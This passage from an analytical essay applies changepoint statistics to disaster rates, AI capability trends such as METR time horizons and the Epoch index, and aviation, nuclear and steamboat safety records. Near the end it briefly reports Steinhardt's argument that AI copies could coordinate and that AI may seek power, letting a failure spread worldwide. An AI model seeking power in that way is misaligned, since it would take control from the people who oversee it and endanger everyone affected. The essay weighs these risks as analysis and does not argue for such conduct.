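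Statisticians have several ways to handle an unknown number of breaks. Daniel Barry and John Hartigan considered every way of dividing a record into consecutive segments, each with its own independent parameters. The probability of a division is then a product of one term per segment, so a computer can reuse the terms across divisions. Siddhartha Chib fitted separate models with no breaks, one break, two breaks and so on. He treated the regimes as hidden states that the process passes through in order, and compared the models by how probable each made the data.

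In *Exact and efficient Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint problems* (2006), Fearnhead built on Barry and Hartigan's approach and drew exact samples of the number and dates of breaks. He also found that Peter Green, in an influential 1995 analysis of the coal data, had stopped his simulation too early and reported the wrong probabilities for the number of breaks. When Green reran the simulation for 25 times as long, his results matched Fearnhead's.

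Fearnhead's results show how a prior that looks neutral can determine the answer. He first used a prior in which rates average about 1.8 disasters a year, then a very diffuse one, which an earlier study had chosen so as to assume as little as possible. The change greatly altered the probabilities for the number of breaks but hardly affected their dates.

The diffuse prior has a mean rate of five million disasters a week. It spreads its probability over so many absurd rates that very little is left for realistic ones. At a rate of one disaster a year, its density is about 13,000 times lower than the first prior's. Each added break creates another regime with its own rate, so this penalty applies again. The penalty is the same wherever the break falls, so the break dates hardly change.

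### Updating the probability each year

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method for detecting breaks while data are still arriving. The method assigns a probability to each possible run length, which is the time since the last break, and updates these probabilities after every observation.

1. For each possible run length, the analyst calculates how probable the new observation is, using only data from that run.
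2. The analyst multiplies each run's probability by this figure, then divides the result between two possibilities. Either the run continues or a break has just occurred.
3. The analyst rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The forecast is the average of the forecasts for each run length, weighted by these probabilities.

The division in step 2 depends on the hazard, the prior probability of a break in each period. For the coal data, Adams and MacKay used a constant hazard of one in 1,000 per week, or about one break every 19 years.

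Suppose an analyst is sure that mines have long averaged three disasters a year, and then several years pass without any. If a break occurs, the new rate comes from the Gamma prior with a = 2 and b = 1. The probability that the rate has changed rises as follows.

| Years in a row without a disaster | Hazard of 1% a year | Hazard of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 21% |
| 2 | 34% | 73% |
| 3 | 85% | 97% |
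| 4 | 99% | Over 99% |

The choice of hazard still matters a great deal after two quiet years but hardly matters after four, because each quiet year has only a 5% chance at the old rate.

A forecaster should also allow for breaks that haven't happened yet. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) treat the parameters of each past regime as draws from a common distribution. They then use the size and duration of past breaks to estimate how soon the next one may come and what may follow it. They apply the method to US Treasury bill rates.

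In the coal example, suppose the current rate is 0.9 a year, each year has a 2% chance of a break, and new rates average 2 a year. The forecast for next year is about 0.9, but the forecast for 20 years ahead is 1.3, because there is a one-in-three chance of at least one break by then.

### Four years without a catastrophe

The prior matters much more for global catastrophes. Suppose the annual rate either stayed at 2%, as in Steinhardt's list, or rose to 20% four years ago. Four years without a catastrophe roughly halve the odds of such a rise, whatever the prior odds were.

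| Prior break probability | After four quiet years | Predicted yearly rate | If there had been one catastrophe | Predicted yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 35% | 8% |
| 50% | 33% | 8% | 83% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 17% | 98% | 20% |

Three forecasters with the same data and the same model end up with predictions that differ by a factor of almost six. Even after a catastrophe, their predictions would still differ by more than a factor of two. The forecaster who began at 90% would need about 25 years without a catastrophe to fall below 10%, whereas four years were enough to settle the question in the coal example.

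If a break would merely double the rate, to 4%, four quiet years would lower a prior of 50% only to 48%.

Even if we were sure that no break has occurred, the 2% rate would not be safe to extrapolate, because one could still occur. At a constant 2% a year, there is a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 25 years. If each of those years also has a 2% chance that the annual rate rises permanently to 20%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 59%.

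### Prior dates in the record of wars

A prior can also affect which breaks an analyst finds in a long record. Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, modified the penalty method that Fagan and colleagues had adapted for war deaths. In the new version the penalty depends on the date:

penalty = β + λ × S

Here β is the ordinary penalty, and S is close to zero near dates the analyst considers likely and close to one far from them. The method therefore makes breaks at unexpected dates harder to find, by an amount that depends on λ, and never makes a break easier to find.

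Jacobs and Chen applied a prior to combat deaths from 1816 to 2007, with 1914 and 1939 as the likely break dates and a spread of ten years around each. The ordinary method found several breaks. With the prior, only 1913 and 1946 remained, which they regard as support for the long peace.

Fagan and colleagues had already found both breaks without such a prior, so the prior didn't create them. But the disappearance of the other breaks is only weak evidence that they were false, because the method is designed to remove breaks far from the chosen dates. If λ equals β, roughly as Jacobs and Chen recommend, a break in 1965 has to improve the fit by about 60% more than one in 1946. This puts 1965 at a disadvantage before the death data are considered, even though the Oslo researchers thought it a plausible date for the start of the long peace. The method also gives no uncertainty intervals for its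 dates.

Some of the extra breaks may have come from the choice of distribution for war sizes. Fagan and colleagues used power laws to allow for enormous wars, while Jacobs and Chen used a Gamma distribution. Its tail is much thinner, so a few huge wars could more easily look like a structural break.

In their simulations, a misplaced prior did most harm when the changes were faint. They generated week-long records of physical activity with 13 changes between sleep and waking, then placed the expected times one to two hours away from the true ones. When activity differed sharply between day and night, the method still found every change. When the difference was small, it missed an average of 1.2 changes per record, compared with 0.5 when the expected times were accurate. (The ordinary method, with no prior on the dates, missed 1.7.)

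### Where a prior on breaks could come from

The prior probability of a break could be estimated from the frequency of past breaks. The coal data contain one or two in 112 years, which suggests a hazard of 1–2% a year for similar records. The estimate improves with more breaks. Fearnhead also analysed 4,050 measurements taken down a borehole, where each break marks a new layer of rock. He found that the most probable hazard was 1.3% per measurement.

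But the result depended on his assumptions about the signal between breaks. The model treated the signal as constant within each layer and found more layers than were realistic. Letting the signal drift within a layer gave a more plausible number of breaks. A forecaster's count of past breaks therefore also depends on how much variation they expect between breaks.

This approach fails for catastrophes. Tests like Steinhardt's can easily miss a break, so nobody has a reliable count of breaks. A forecaster could instead count breaks in other series, such as accident rates in particular industries, but would then have to decide which industries resemble AI.

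A mechanism can show more than a frequency can, including when to expect a break, in which direction and perhaps how large. The 1887 Act gives a date and a direction but not a size. The Act is a safer basis for a prior if the analyst chose it before seeing the data. An analyst who notices a fall around 1890, looks for an explanation and then uses the Act to justify a prior has counted the same evidence twice.

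Expert judgement is the remaining option, and often the only one available for AI. The two-rate model can help experts check what their forecasts imply. If the two annual rates are 2% and 20%, an expert who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe next year implicitly assigns a probability of one in six to the higher rate, since 2% + 18% × 1/6 = 5%. The expert may find it easier to defend or revise the one in six than the 5%.

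Experts also disagree about the prior probability of a break. The sceptical forecasters who assumed that the world usually changes slowly in effect started from a low one. An average of the experts' answers would depend on which experts were asked.

### Whether data could ever settle it

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that for some risks, no amount of uneventful data will lead people with different priors to agree. No asteroid has ever caused human extinction, but astronomers can measure orbits, and those measurements move everyone towards a similar estimate. With AI, according to the essay, a theory that predicts disaster and a theory that predicts safety fit the history so far equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them (how probable the data are under one theory divided by how probable they are under the other) stays close to one. The essay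 claims that even after a thousand years of safe AI, people's estimates would still depend on their priors.

This is too strong for a theory that gives a yearly rate. In the two-rate example, each quiet year lowers the odds of the higher rate by only 16%, but a thousand such years would leave it with practically no chance of being true.

The argument works much better for a theory that the danger begins only once AI passes some level of ability. Quiet years before that point are just as probable whether the theory is true or false, so they are no evidence either way. They become evidence once the theory's supporters say when they expect AI to reach that level. For example, if they think AI has a 10% chance of reaching it next year, and a 50% chance of causing immediate catastrophe if it does, a quiet year is 5% less probable under their theory than under one with no such danger.

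The essay also argues that the same event can move two people's estimates of the risk in opposite directions. Suppose a new AI model finds many unknown software flaws. One person concludes that AI's abilities are outrunning human control and raises their estimate. Another expects the discovery to frighten governments into regulating AI and lowers theirs. More data of this kind could push them further apart, because they disagree about what each theory predicts as well as which theory was more likely at the start. They could still learn from observations whose meaning they agreed on beforehand, such as whether governments tighten the rules within a year of the discovery.

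## Breaks in AI capability and compute series

Unlike global catastrophes, new AI models appear every few weeks, and researchers score many of them soon afterwards. People who think AI has made old base rates obsolete often point to how fast these scores are rising. Researchers can use a break test to check whether the pace has changed, although a faster pace alone wouldn't show that disasters have become more likely.

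### One scale for 38 benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Most cover a narrow range of difficulty, so early models score close to zero and new ones score close to 100% within a year or two. A single benchmark's record is therefore usually too short to test for a structural break.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. A school could compare pupils who took different exams in the same way, as long as enough of them took more than one. The formula is

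expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units above should score 98%.

The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. They did not use release dates, so the fit doesn't assume any trend over time. It puts GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. Among frontier models, those that were the most capable to date when released, capability grew by an average of 0.55 units a year.

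They then fitted two straight lines to the frontier models and found that the best date to switch between them was April 2024. Growth was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just short of the twofold rise they required to call a change an acceleration. The near miss means little, because the rule compares the estimated ratio with a fixed cut-off and doesn't account for the uncertainty in the estimate. The same data would have easily passed a cut-off of 1.5.

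Developers may also have tuned their models to well-known benchmarks. To check, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that AI companies report results for with benchmarks they don't. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Growth at the new rate adds about 0.5 units more over 18 months than growth at the old rate, so tuning on this scale could explain only a small part of the break.

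### How quickly the method detects an acceleration

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data in which they knew the answer.

1. They generated several years of artificial models whose capability rose along a straight line, with some noise. From a chosen date, it rose two, four or eight times as fast.
2. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 artificial benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%.
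3. They estimated the capabilities from these scores, fitted two lines to the frontier models and checked whether the second line was steep enough to count as an acceleration.
4. They recorded how many months of data after the true change the method needed.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all models accelerated, while van Norden's test needed about six quarters for an even chance of detecting a doubling of Canadian productivity growth. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which became about four times as long when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level.

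This speed comes with many false alarms. When there was no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The tests in earlier sections allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely when there was an acceleration as when there wasn't. An alarm would then raise a 20% probability of an acceleration to about 40%.

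The size of the acceleration hardly affected the speed of detection, although a method that responded mainly to the change in slope should detect an eightfold rise much sooner than a twofold one. Some of the quick detections were probably false alarms that happened to come at the right time. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

The April 2024 break is better supported than an alarm after three months, because it draws on about a year and a half of later models. Epoch AI, the research institute where most of the team worked, uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different numerical scale. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, reported that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year. In Epoch's September 2026 update, growth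 since September 2024 was 14 points a year. The score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows no clear second break since 2024.

### Time horizons and the choice of start date

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of mostly software tasks. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the time horizon's doubling times since 2023 for both the earlier and the larger task sets.

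| Start of the period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 7 months | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Trends measured from later starting points are faster. A break in 2024 would produce this pattern, but so would gradual acceleration since 2019.

Later data support the choice of 2024. METR had already suggested a speed-up in 2024 in its original report, in March 2025, but that estimate rested on only six data points, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* calls it "pretty speculative". The models released since then have kept to the faster pace, and they could not have influenced the original choice of 2024.

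Since 2024, time horizons have grown about tenfold a year on the old tasks and 17-fold on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. The speed-up appears with both sets, so the change of tasks can't have caused it, but the change does make the size of the speed-up uncertain.

Recent measurements are harder to use because METR has few tasks left that are difficult enough for the newest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger task set as nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". If an analyst entered 16 hours for every model above the limit, growth would appear to stop even if it had continued. METR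 also tests only some new models, and its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that it may skip certain releases.

According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A model had come close to that by the spring, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

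*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the faster pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, from a small base, but they cannot keep expanding it so quickly once it takes up a large share of their computing budget. If the pace does slow, 2024 would mark the start of a temporary regime.

### One set of experiments, two results

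*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the narrower skill of choosing experiments in AI research and drawing the right conclusions from them. In each of eight research tasks, a model or a human expert proposed experiments, and a separate AI coder, the same one for every participant, carried them out. Each attempt had 40 hours on one specialised processor. The researchers compared each model with the best human attempt at each task in two ways.

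- The compute multiplier compares the processor time that the human and the model needed to reach the same score. A model that needs half as much time as the human has a multiplier of 2.
- The performance multiplier compares final scores and ignores time. A deliberately weak solution counts as 0 and the best human result as 1.

The search for a break covered every release date with at least three models on each side. Testing many dates raises the chance of finding a false break, so the search was repeated on 3,000 artificial series without a break.

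| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Largest F (sup-F) | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Bootstrap p-value | Below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Date of the largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before, 3.0 months after | 14.6 months throughout |

The estimated break date, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, is much less certain than the speed-up itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the compute multiplier's break fell on that date in only 48% of draws, and on the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. The performance multiplier's largest F-statistic came at the same date, so its p-value of 0.12 is better read as weak evidence of a speed-up than as evidence of steady growth.

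The two measures can disagree because scores rise quickly at first and then level off. Suppose the best human scores 0.6 after 5 hours, 0.8 after 10, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that uses its full 40 hours would have the following multipliers.

| Model's final score | Human's time to reach it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 hours | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 10 hours | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 20 hours | 0.5 |
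| 1.0 | 40 hours | 1 |

The compute multiplier can have a break even when new models' final scores rise steadily. If the scores rise by 0.1 every six months, the multiplier first takes a year to double, then only six months.

The real results show a similar contrast. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by 13%, from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold, from 0.84 to 2.30. The break in the compute multiplier means that models now reach a given result much sooner, but their final results have improved much more slowly. The compute multiplier may still be the better guide to how much AI could speed up research.

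The trend in the compute multiplier also broke when the researchers plotted it against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of the date (sup-F 14.5, p = 0.003). The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points after, so faster growth in general capability can't explain the break.

This evidence comes from only 17 frontier models from two companies. Six came out in the two and a half years before GPT-5.2, so the earlier trend is especially uncertain, with a 95% interval for its doubling time of 6.6 to 54 months. Successive models from one company also share methods and data, but the artificial series treated each model's deviation from the trend as independent, so the real p-value is probably higher than the one reported. With an F of 26.5, it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion. Even without the two newest models, 82% of the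 resampled data sets had a significant break.

Longer thinking could account for some of the speed-up. Jaffe and Sherburn ran nearly all the reasoning models at their highest available effort setting, and newer models may allow more thinking than older ones. Claude Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low effort and 1.29 at maximum effort. But even the low figure is almost five times Claude Opus 4.5's multiplier, and that model was released in November 2025.

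### A smooth curve can look like a break

Zivot's simulation of a drifting slope gave a high sup-F without any sudden break, and a smooth acceleration can do the same. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves this for a broad class of curves that bend smoothly upwards. Given a long enough record, a sup-F test will almost certainly reject a single straight line and pick out a date when nothing in particular happened.

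For example, suppose capability grows with the square of time, without noise. Splitting the record in the middle removes 94% of the residual sum of squares, more than any other split, so the estimated "break" is always at the midpoint of the data. If the record runs from the start of 2019 to the start of 2025, the break falls at the start of 2022, and adding two more years of data moves it to the start of 2023.

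This suggests two checks on an apparent break. Its estimated date should stay roughly the same as new data are added, and growth should be steady on each side of it. Ho et al. and Epoch both estimated a break in April 2024, but their data end within a few months of each other, so their agreement is a weak test of whether the date is stable.

The second check fits a sudden increase in the pace of growth better than a continuing acceleration. Epoch estimated growth of 15 points a year for April 2024 to December 2025 and 14 points a year for September 2024 to September 2026. The midpoint of the second period is about seven months later, so if growth were still accelerating, the second estimate should have been higher. But seven months is a short interval, and a gradual acceleration that ended in 2024 or 2025 would also fit these estimates.

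TasteVal has too little later data for either check. Before splitting the compute multiplier's trend, Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that a single line was too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which is what a smooth upward curve would produce. Their test compared one line with two, so it shows that growth sped up but not that it did so suddenly.

Analysts can instead test for curvature by adding a curved term to the straight line and checking whether it improves the fit. Vera-Valdés did this for global temperature and repeated the test each month as the record grew. Judged one at a time, the tests became significant in 2016 or 2017 in three of the five temperature records. After he corrected for running the test 432 times, the first significant results in those records came six to seven and a half years later. Anyone who retests AI progress after every major release needs a similar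 correction.

### Placebo dates and the launch of ChatGPT

As with wars, people can find a plausible cause for almost any estimated break in AI progress. Researchers can guard against this by running the same test on placebo dates, when nothing notable happened. If the test finds equally strong breaks on those dates as on the date of the supposed cause, the apparent effect is probably noise.

In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) applied this idea to every month of 2022. Four months contained a milestone, including the launches of the image generator DALL-E 2 in April and ChatGPT in November. The other eight served as placebos. For each month, the researchers fitted one model to the surrounding 24 months and separate models to the 12 months before and the 12 months after, then measured how much the split improved predictions of AI patent publications and of Google searches about AI.

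A placebo month, February, ranked first, and ChatGPT's month ranked 11th of 12. On average, the milestone months scored about the same as the placebo months. Someone who tested only April would have found a small improvement and credited it to DALL-E 2.

The result is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT's launch changed the course of AI. The study measured patents and public attention, not what models could do. The US patent office normally publishes applications about 18 months after filing, so applications for most inventions that ChatGPT inspired would have appeared after the data ended in December 2023. Splitting the data made the overall score worse in ten of the 12 months, probably because 12 months are too few to fit such a complicated model. The test also could not have reached significance at the usual 5% level, because even ranking first among 12 months has an 8% chance of happening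 by luck.

A placebo test of the April 2024 break would need many more candidate dates. The searches in TasteVal come closer, because they try every eligible release date and use artificial series to show how large the best result tends to be by chance.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations developers use to train a model. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues proposed two breaks in its growth. Before about 2010, it doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with improvements in computer chips. It then doubled about every six months as deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) became popular. In late 2015, companies began training a separate group of models with 10 to 100 times as much compute.

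Around 2010, annual growth in compute rose from about 1.5-fold to fourfold, a change large enough to see without a sensitive statistical test. The change in 2015 was closer to a location shift, because the largest projects jumped to a higher level of compute. Identifying this second change depends on how researchers separate large-scale models from ordinary ones.

In 2024 Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated that the training compute of frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, or doubling every five to six months. This is close to the pace that began around 2010, so it does not suggest a third break, although Ho and colleagues note that growth in compute may slow.

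If compute kept growing at that pace, the faster rise in capability after April 2024 must have had another source. Ho and colleagues' main estimate implies that a 4.5-fold increase in compute adds about 0.25 units of capability. That leaves about 0.10 units a year from everything else before the break and 0.44 after it. The split is rough because they estimated the effect of compute from only three families of models. Depending on which of the three estimates is used, the contribution from everything else rose between three- and eightfold.

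Ho and colleagues attribute the faster progress after September 2024 largely to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Reasoning models could still be the main cause, since the data may not date the break to within five months. But if progress was already speeding up in the spring, something else contributed.

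### Whether the series broke

There is good evidence that AI capability has grown faster since about 2024. Ho and colleagues estimated a formula relating their capability scale to METR's time horizons. By this formula, growth of 0.352 units a year corresponds to the horizon doubling every 6.4 months, and growth of 0.689 units a year to it doubling every 3.3 months. METR's own figures are about 6.4 months since 2019 and 2.9 months since 2024. The two sets of figures match closely partly because Ho and colleagues used METR's data to estimate the formula and both series include many of the same models.

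It is unclear whether this was a sudden break or a gradual acceleration, though the steady growth of Epoch's index since 2024 makes a sudden break somewhat more likely. The index shows no sign of another break in late 2025, and METR's tasks are too easy to show whether there was one. TasteVal's compute multiplier very probably did start growing faster around then, but it is only one measure of one skill, based on eight tasks. The only clear change in the growth rate of training compute came around 2010.

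## Aviation and nuclear power as tests of whether growth raises disaster rates

A technology that improves twice as fast does not necessarily cause disasters twice as often. A more capable AI system may make fewer mistakes, but people may also use it more and trust it with more dangerous work. An analyst can separate these effects by writing the disaster rate as a product:

disaster rate = exposure × initiating failures per unit of exposure × probability that a failure escalates

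Exposure is the amount of activity that could produce an accident, such as flights, reactor-years or hours of AI agent use. An initiating failure is the first thing to go wrong, such as an engine fire. It escalates if nothing stops it from becoming a disaster. The chemical plant's explosion rate had the same form, with pressure rises as the initiating failures.

Suppose people use a machine for a million hours a year, it fails 20 times per million hours, and one failure in 1,000 becomes a disaster. That gives 0.02 disasters a year. If use grows tenfold while failures per hour fall fivefold, the yearly rate doubles to 0.04. If each failure also becomes three times as likely to cause a disaster, the yearly rate is 0.12, six times the original, even though disasters per hour of use have fallen by 40%.

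### Fifty years of air travel

In a 2024 study, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk of dying per boarding on scheduled passenger flights. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* reports the recent figures, and ScienceAlert's *Study ranks air safety records and there's some good news* gives the earlier ones.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
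| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk per boarding fell by a factor of 39, or by about half every ten years. The pace of improvement has not slowed, even though each halving starts from a lower risk (Fortune, 2025).

Total deaths fell by much less than the risk per passenger, because far more people now fly. Airlines carried roughly 400 million passengers a year in the early 1970s, and the risk at that time implies about 1,100 deaths a year. They now carry about four billion, and the 2018–22 risk implies about 290 deaths a year. Deaths therefore fell by a factor of about four even though the number of passengers grew tenfold.

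A forecaster in 1975 who knew how much air travel would grow and assumed a constant risk per boarding would have predicted more than 11,000 deaths a year. One who assumed a constant number of deaths per year would have predicted 1,100. Both forecasts are too high, but the second is much closer because safety improvements offset the growth in air travel.

Counts of accidents show where the remaining risk comes from. The International Air Transport Association counted 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 1.13 accidents per million flights, including accidents that only damaged the aircraft. Seven of the 46 accidents killed someone on board, so

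40.6 × 1.13 × 0.15 ≈ 7 fatal accidents

There had been only one fatal accident in 2023. If five a year is normal, seven or more will happen in about one year in four, so the jump from one to seven could be chance. Death tolls vary even more. Barnett (2019) reports in *Airline Safety* that accidents killed seven of the four billion passengers on scheduled flights in 2017, when the average risk for that decade implied about 500 deaths. In June 2025 an Air India crash killed 241 people on board, nearly as many as the 2018–22 risk implies for a whole year.

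Aviation's safety record depends on the pace of growth as well as on engineering. Boardings grew by about 60% per decade, so halving the risk per boarding every decade was enough to reduce total deaths. If the use of AI agents doubled every year and their safety improved only as fast as aviation's, the disaster rate would be about 500 times as high after ten years.

One plane crash rarely causes another. The Boeing 737 MAX came closest to an exception, because the same flight-control software, installed on every plane of that model, contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. But the crashes came more than four months apart, and regulators grounded the rest of the fleet after the second.

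The accident figures also leave out harm to passengers from other causes. Barnett and Reig Torra separately estimated that the spread of Covid-19 on planes led to about 4,760 deaths between March 2020 and December 2022, far more than accidents caused. An analyst tracking only accidents would have missed the most dangerous change in flying for decades.

### Fewer nuclear accidents, with a heavier tail

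Nuclear disasters are too rare for a table like the one for aviation, so Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, defined accidents broadly, as events that killed at least one person or caused at least $50,000 in damage. They collected 174 from 1946 to 2014, including accidents at mines and fuel plants as well as reactors. They converted all losses into 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million, and concentrated on events that cost at least $20 million because smaller ones often go unreported.

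The number of these events per reactor fell from the 1970s onward, dropped noticeably after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 and then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 a year. With 388 reactors running, that is about one event a year.

A model with separate trends before and after Chernobyl fitted the data somewhat better than a model with a single trend, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Wheatley and colleagues chose the date because they already knew about the disaster. Choosing a date in hindsight is more defensible here than it was for wars, since anyone could have predicted in 1986 that the industry would respond.

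The size of accidents also changed, apparently soon after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The median cost of an event fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But costs after 1980 have a very heavy tail:

probability that an event costs more than x = (x / $20 million)^(−0.55)

Each tenfold increase in cost makes a nuclear event only about 3.5 times rarer, which is almost the same rate as for deaths in wars. At this rate, about one event in 30 costs more than $10 billion. Before 1980, events became rarer much faster as cost rose, and an exponential distribution with the pre-1980 median would make a $10 billion event practically impossible. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 events.

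In the disaster-rate formula, failures per reactor fell, but the chance that a failure escalated into an enormous accident seems to have risen. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better controls may suppress moderate accidents while leading to more extreme ones. They also suggest that part of the change may have come from operators reporting more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median without making any reactor safer.

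The evidence that escalation became more likely is weaker than it looks. A test comparing costs before and after 1980 gives a p-value of 0.015, but it responds to any difference between the two distributions, including the fall in the median. The list also has only 44 large events before 1980. Even if their costs had followed the later, heavier-tailed distribution, there would be a 45% chance that none cost as much as Chernobyl (about $30 billion), so the absence of such an event before 1980 may be due to chance.

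Forecasts from such a heavy tail depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. Wheatley and colleagues put the average loss at about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if one could be ten times worse. With no upper limit, the average is infinite. They first estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, then lengthened that period to 60–150 years in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016) after expanding the list to 216 events.

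### Disputes over the nuclear data

The dollar figures reflect both the physical danger of an accident and the decisions made after it. A government that evacuates a larger area increases the cost, even if it reduces the radiation people receive. The list also draws on reports in English, so it probably misses more accidents in some countries than in others. Wheatley and colleagues had to build their own database because the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't publish a complete one. They note that French operators alone report about 12,000 events a year, of which regulators class 600–800 as significant for safety.

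Nuclear power's safety record looks much better when measured in deaths instead of dollars. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) compared accidents that killed at least five people across energy sources, including estimates of later deaths, and judged nuclear power's record to be very good. It also describes how reactor designs have become safer with each generation. This record is compatible with a heavy tail in costs, because an accident can cost tens of billions of dollars without killing many people. A global catastrophe is defined by deaths, so the heavy tail in costs is only indirect evidence about the risk of one.

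Even the evidence that the nuclear industry learned from its accidents depends on the accident database used. Rose and Sweeting (2016) looked for learning in two databases, one compiled by the Guardian newspaper and one by Sovacool, and found little in one and none in the other. They also estimated from past core-melt accidents that more than one such accident could happen within the next decade. None has happened since, but if the expected number was one, the chance of having none in ten years was 37%, so their absence does little to discredit the estimate.

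### Steamboats before 1852

Steamboats show what can happen when exposure grows faster than safety improves. The rivers of the American West had 17 steamboats in 1817 and more than 700 by the mid-1850s. Many used high-pressure boilers, which were light and powerful but could explode if the metal was weak or the crew let the water run low. A US Patent Office report counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed about 2,560 people.

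Growth of this size can outweigh a large improvement in safety. If each boat's risk had fallen by three quarters while the fleet grew 40-fold, explosions would still have become ten times as frequent. A passenger in 1850 could have been safer than one in 1820 even if newspapers reported far more disasters.

Congress passed a first steamboat safety law in 1838, but it required inspections without setting clear standards for them, and serious explosions continued. The 1852 law required pressure tests, limited boiler pressure, made engineers obtain licences and created a federal inspection service. Deaths from explosions then fell, but in 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, a badly overloaded boat carrying freed prisoners of war, exploded and killed more than 1,100 people.

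Forty-one years passed between the first steamboat on the western rivers and an effective safety law. The country could take that long to learn because even the worst explosion destroyed only one boat. If an explosion could have spread to the whole fleet, the country would have had no time for a second attempt at the law.

### Properties that let a failure spread

Steinhardt, who compiled the list of global catastrophes since 1500, accepts that new technology alone is a poor reason to expect another. He looks for technologies that share properties with past causes of catastrophe. He argues that something can affect the whole world only if it is enormous from the start, like a volcanic eruption, or has a way to spread. Pathogens spread by copying themselves, and armies and states by coordinating large numbers of people.

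Developers can run many copies of an AI model, and the copies can work together. Steinhardt adds that AI can adapt quickly to new data and may seek power. Few earlier technologies have these properties, so he gives limited weight to the fact that past technologies have not caused a catastrophe.

Steinhardt's second set of cases is the extinction of other species. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly 34% of mammal species died out, compared with the 4% or so expected at the normal rate. Following earlier reviews, he attributes much of this to human hunting, whose effects were worsened in places by a changing climate. Losses were smallest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans.

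Most predators never exterminate their prey, because prey evolve defences and predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans were unusual because they entered places where animals had no defences against them, and could live on other food as one species disappeared.

This argument is mainly about escalation. It gives reasons why an AI failure might spread further than a boiler explosion, but doesn't show how often one would. Steinhardt started from catastrophes and looked for what they had in common, which can make a property seem more dangerous than it is. Nearly all pathogens copy themselves without killing 1% of humanity, and computer viruses have done the same for forty years. To estimate the risk, he would also need to count the things that had these properties and did little harm.

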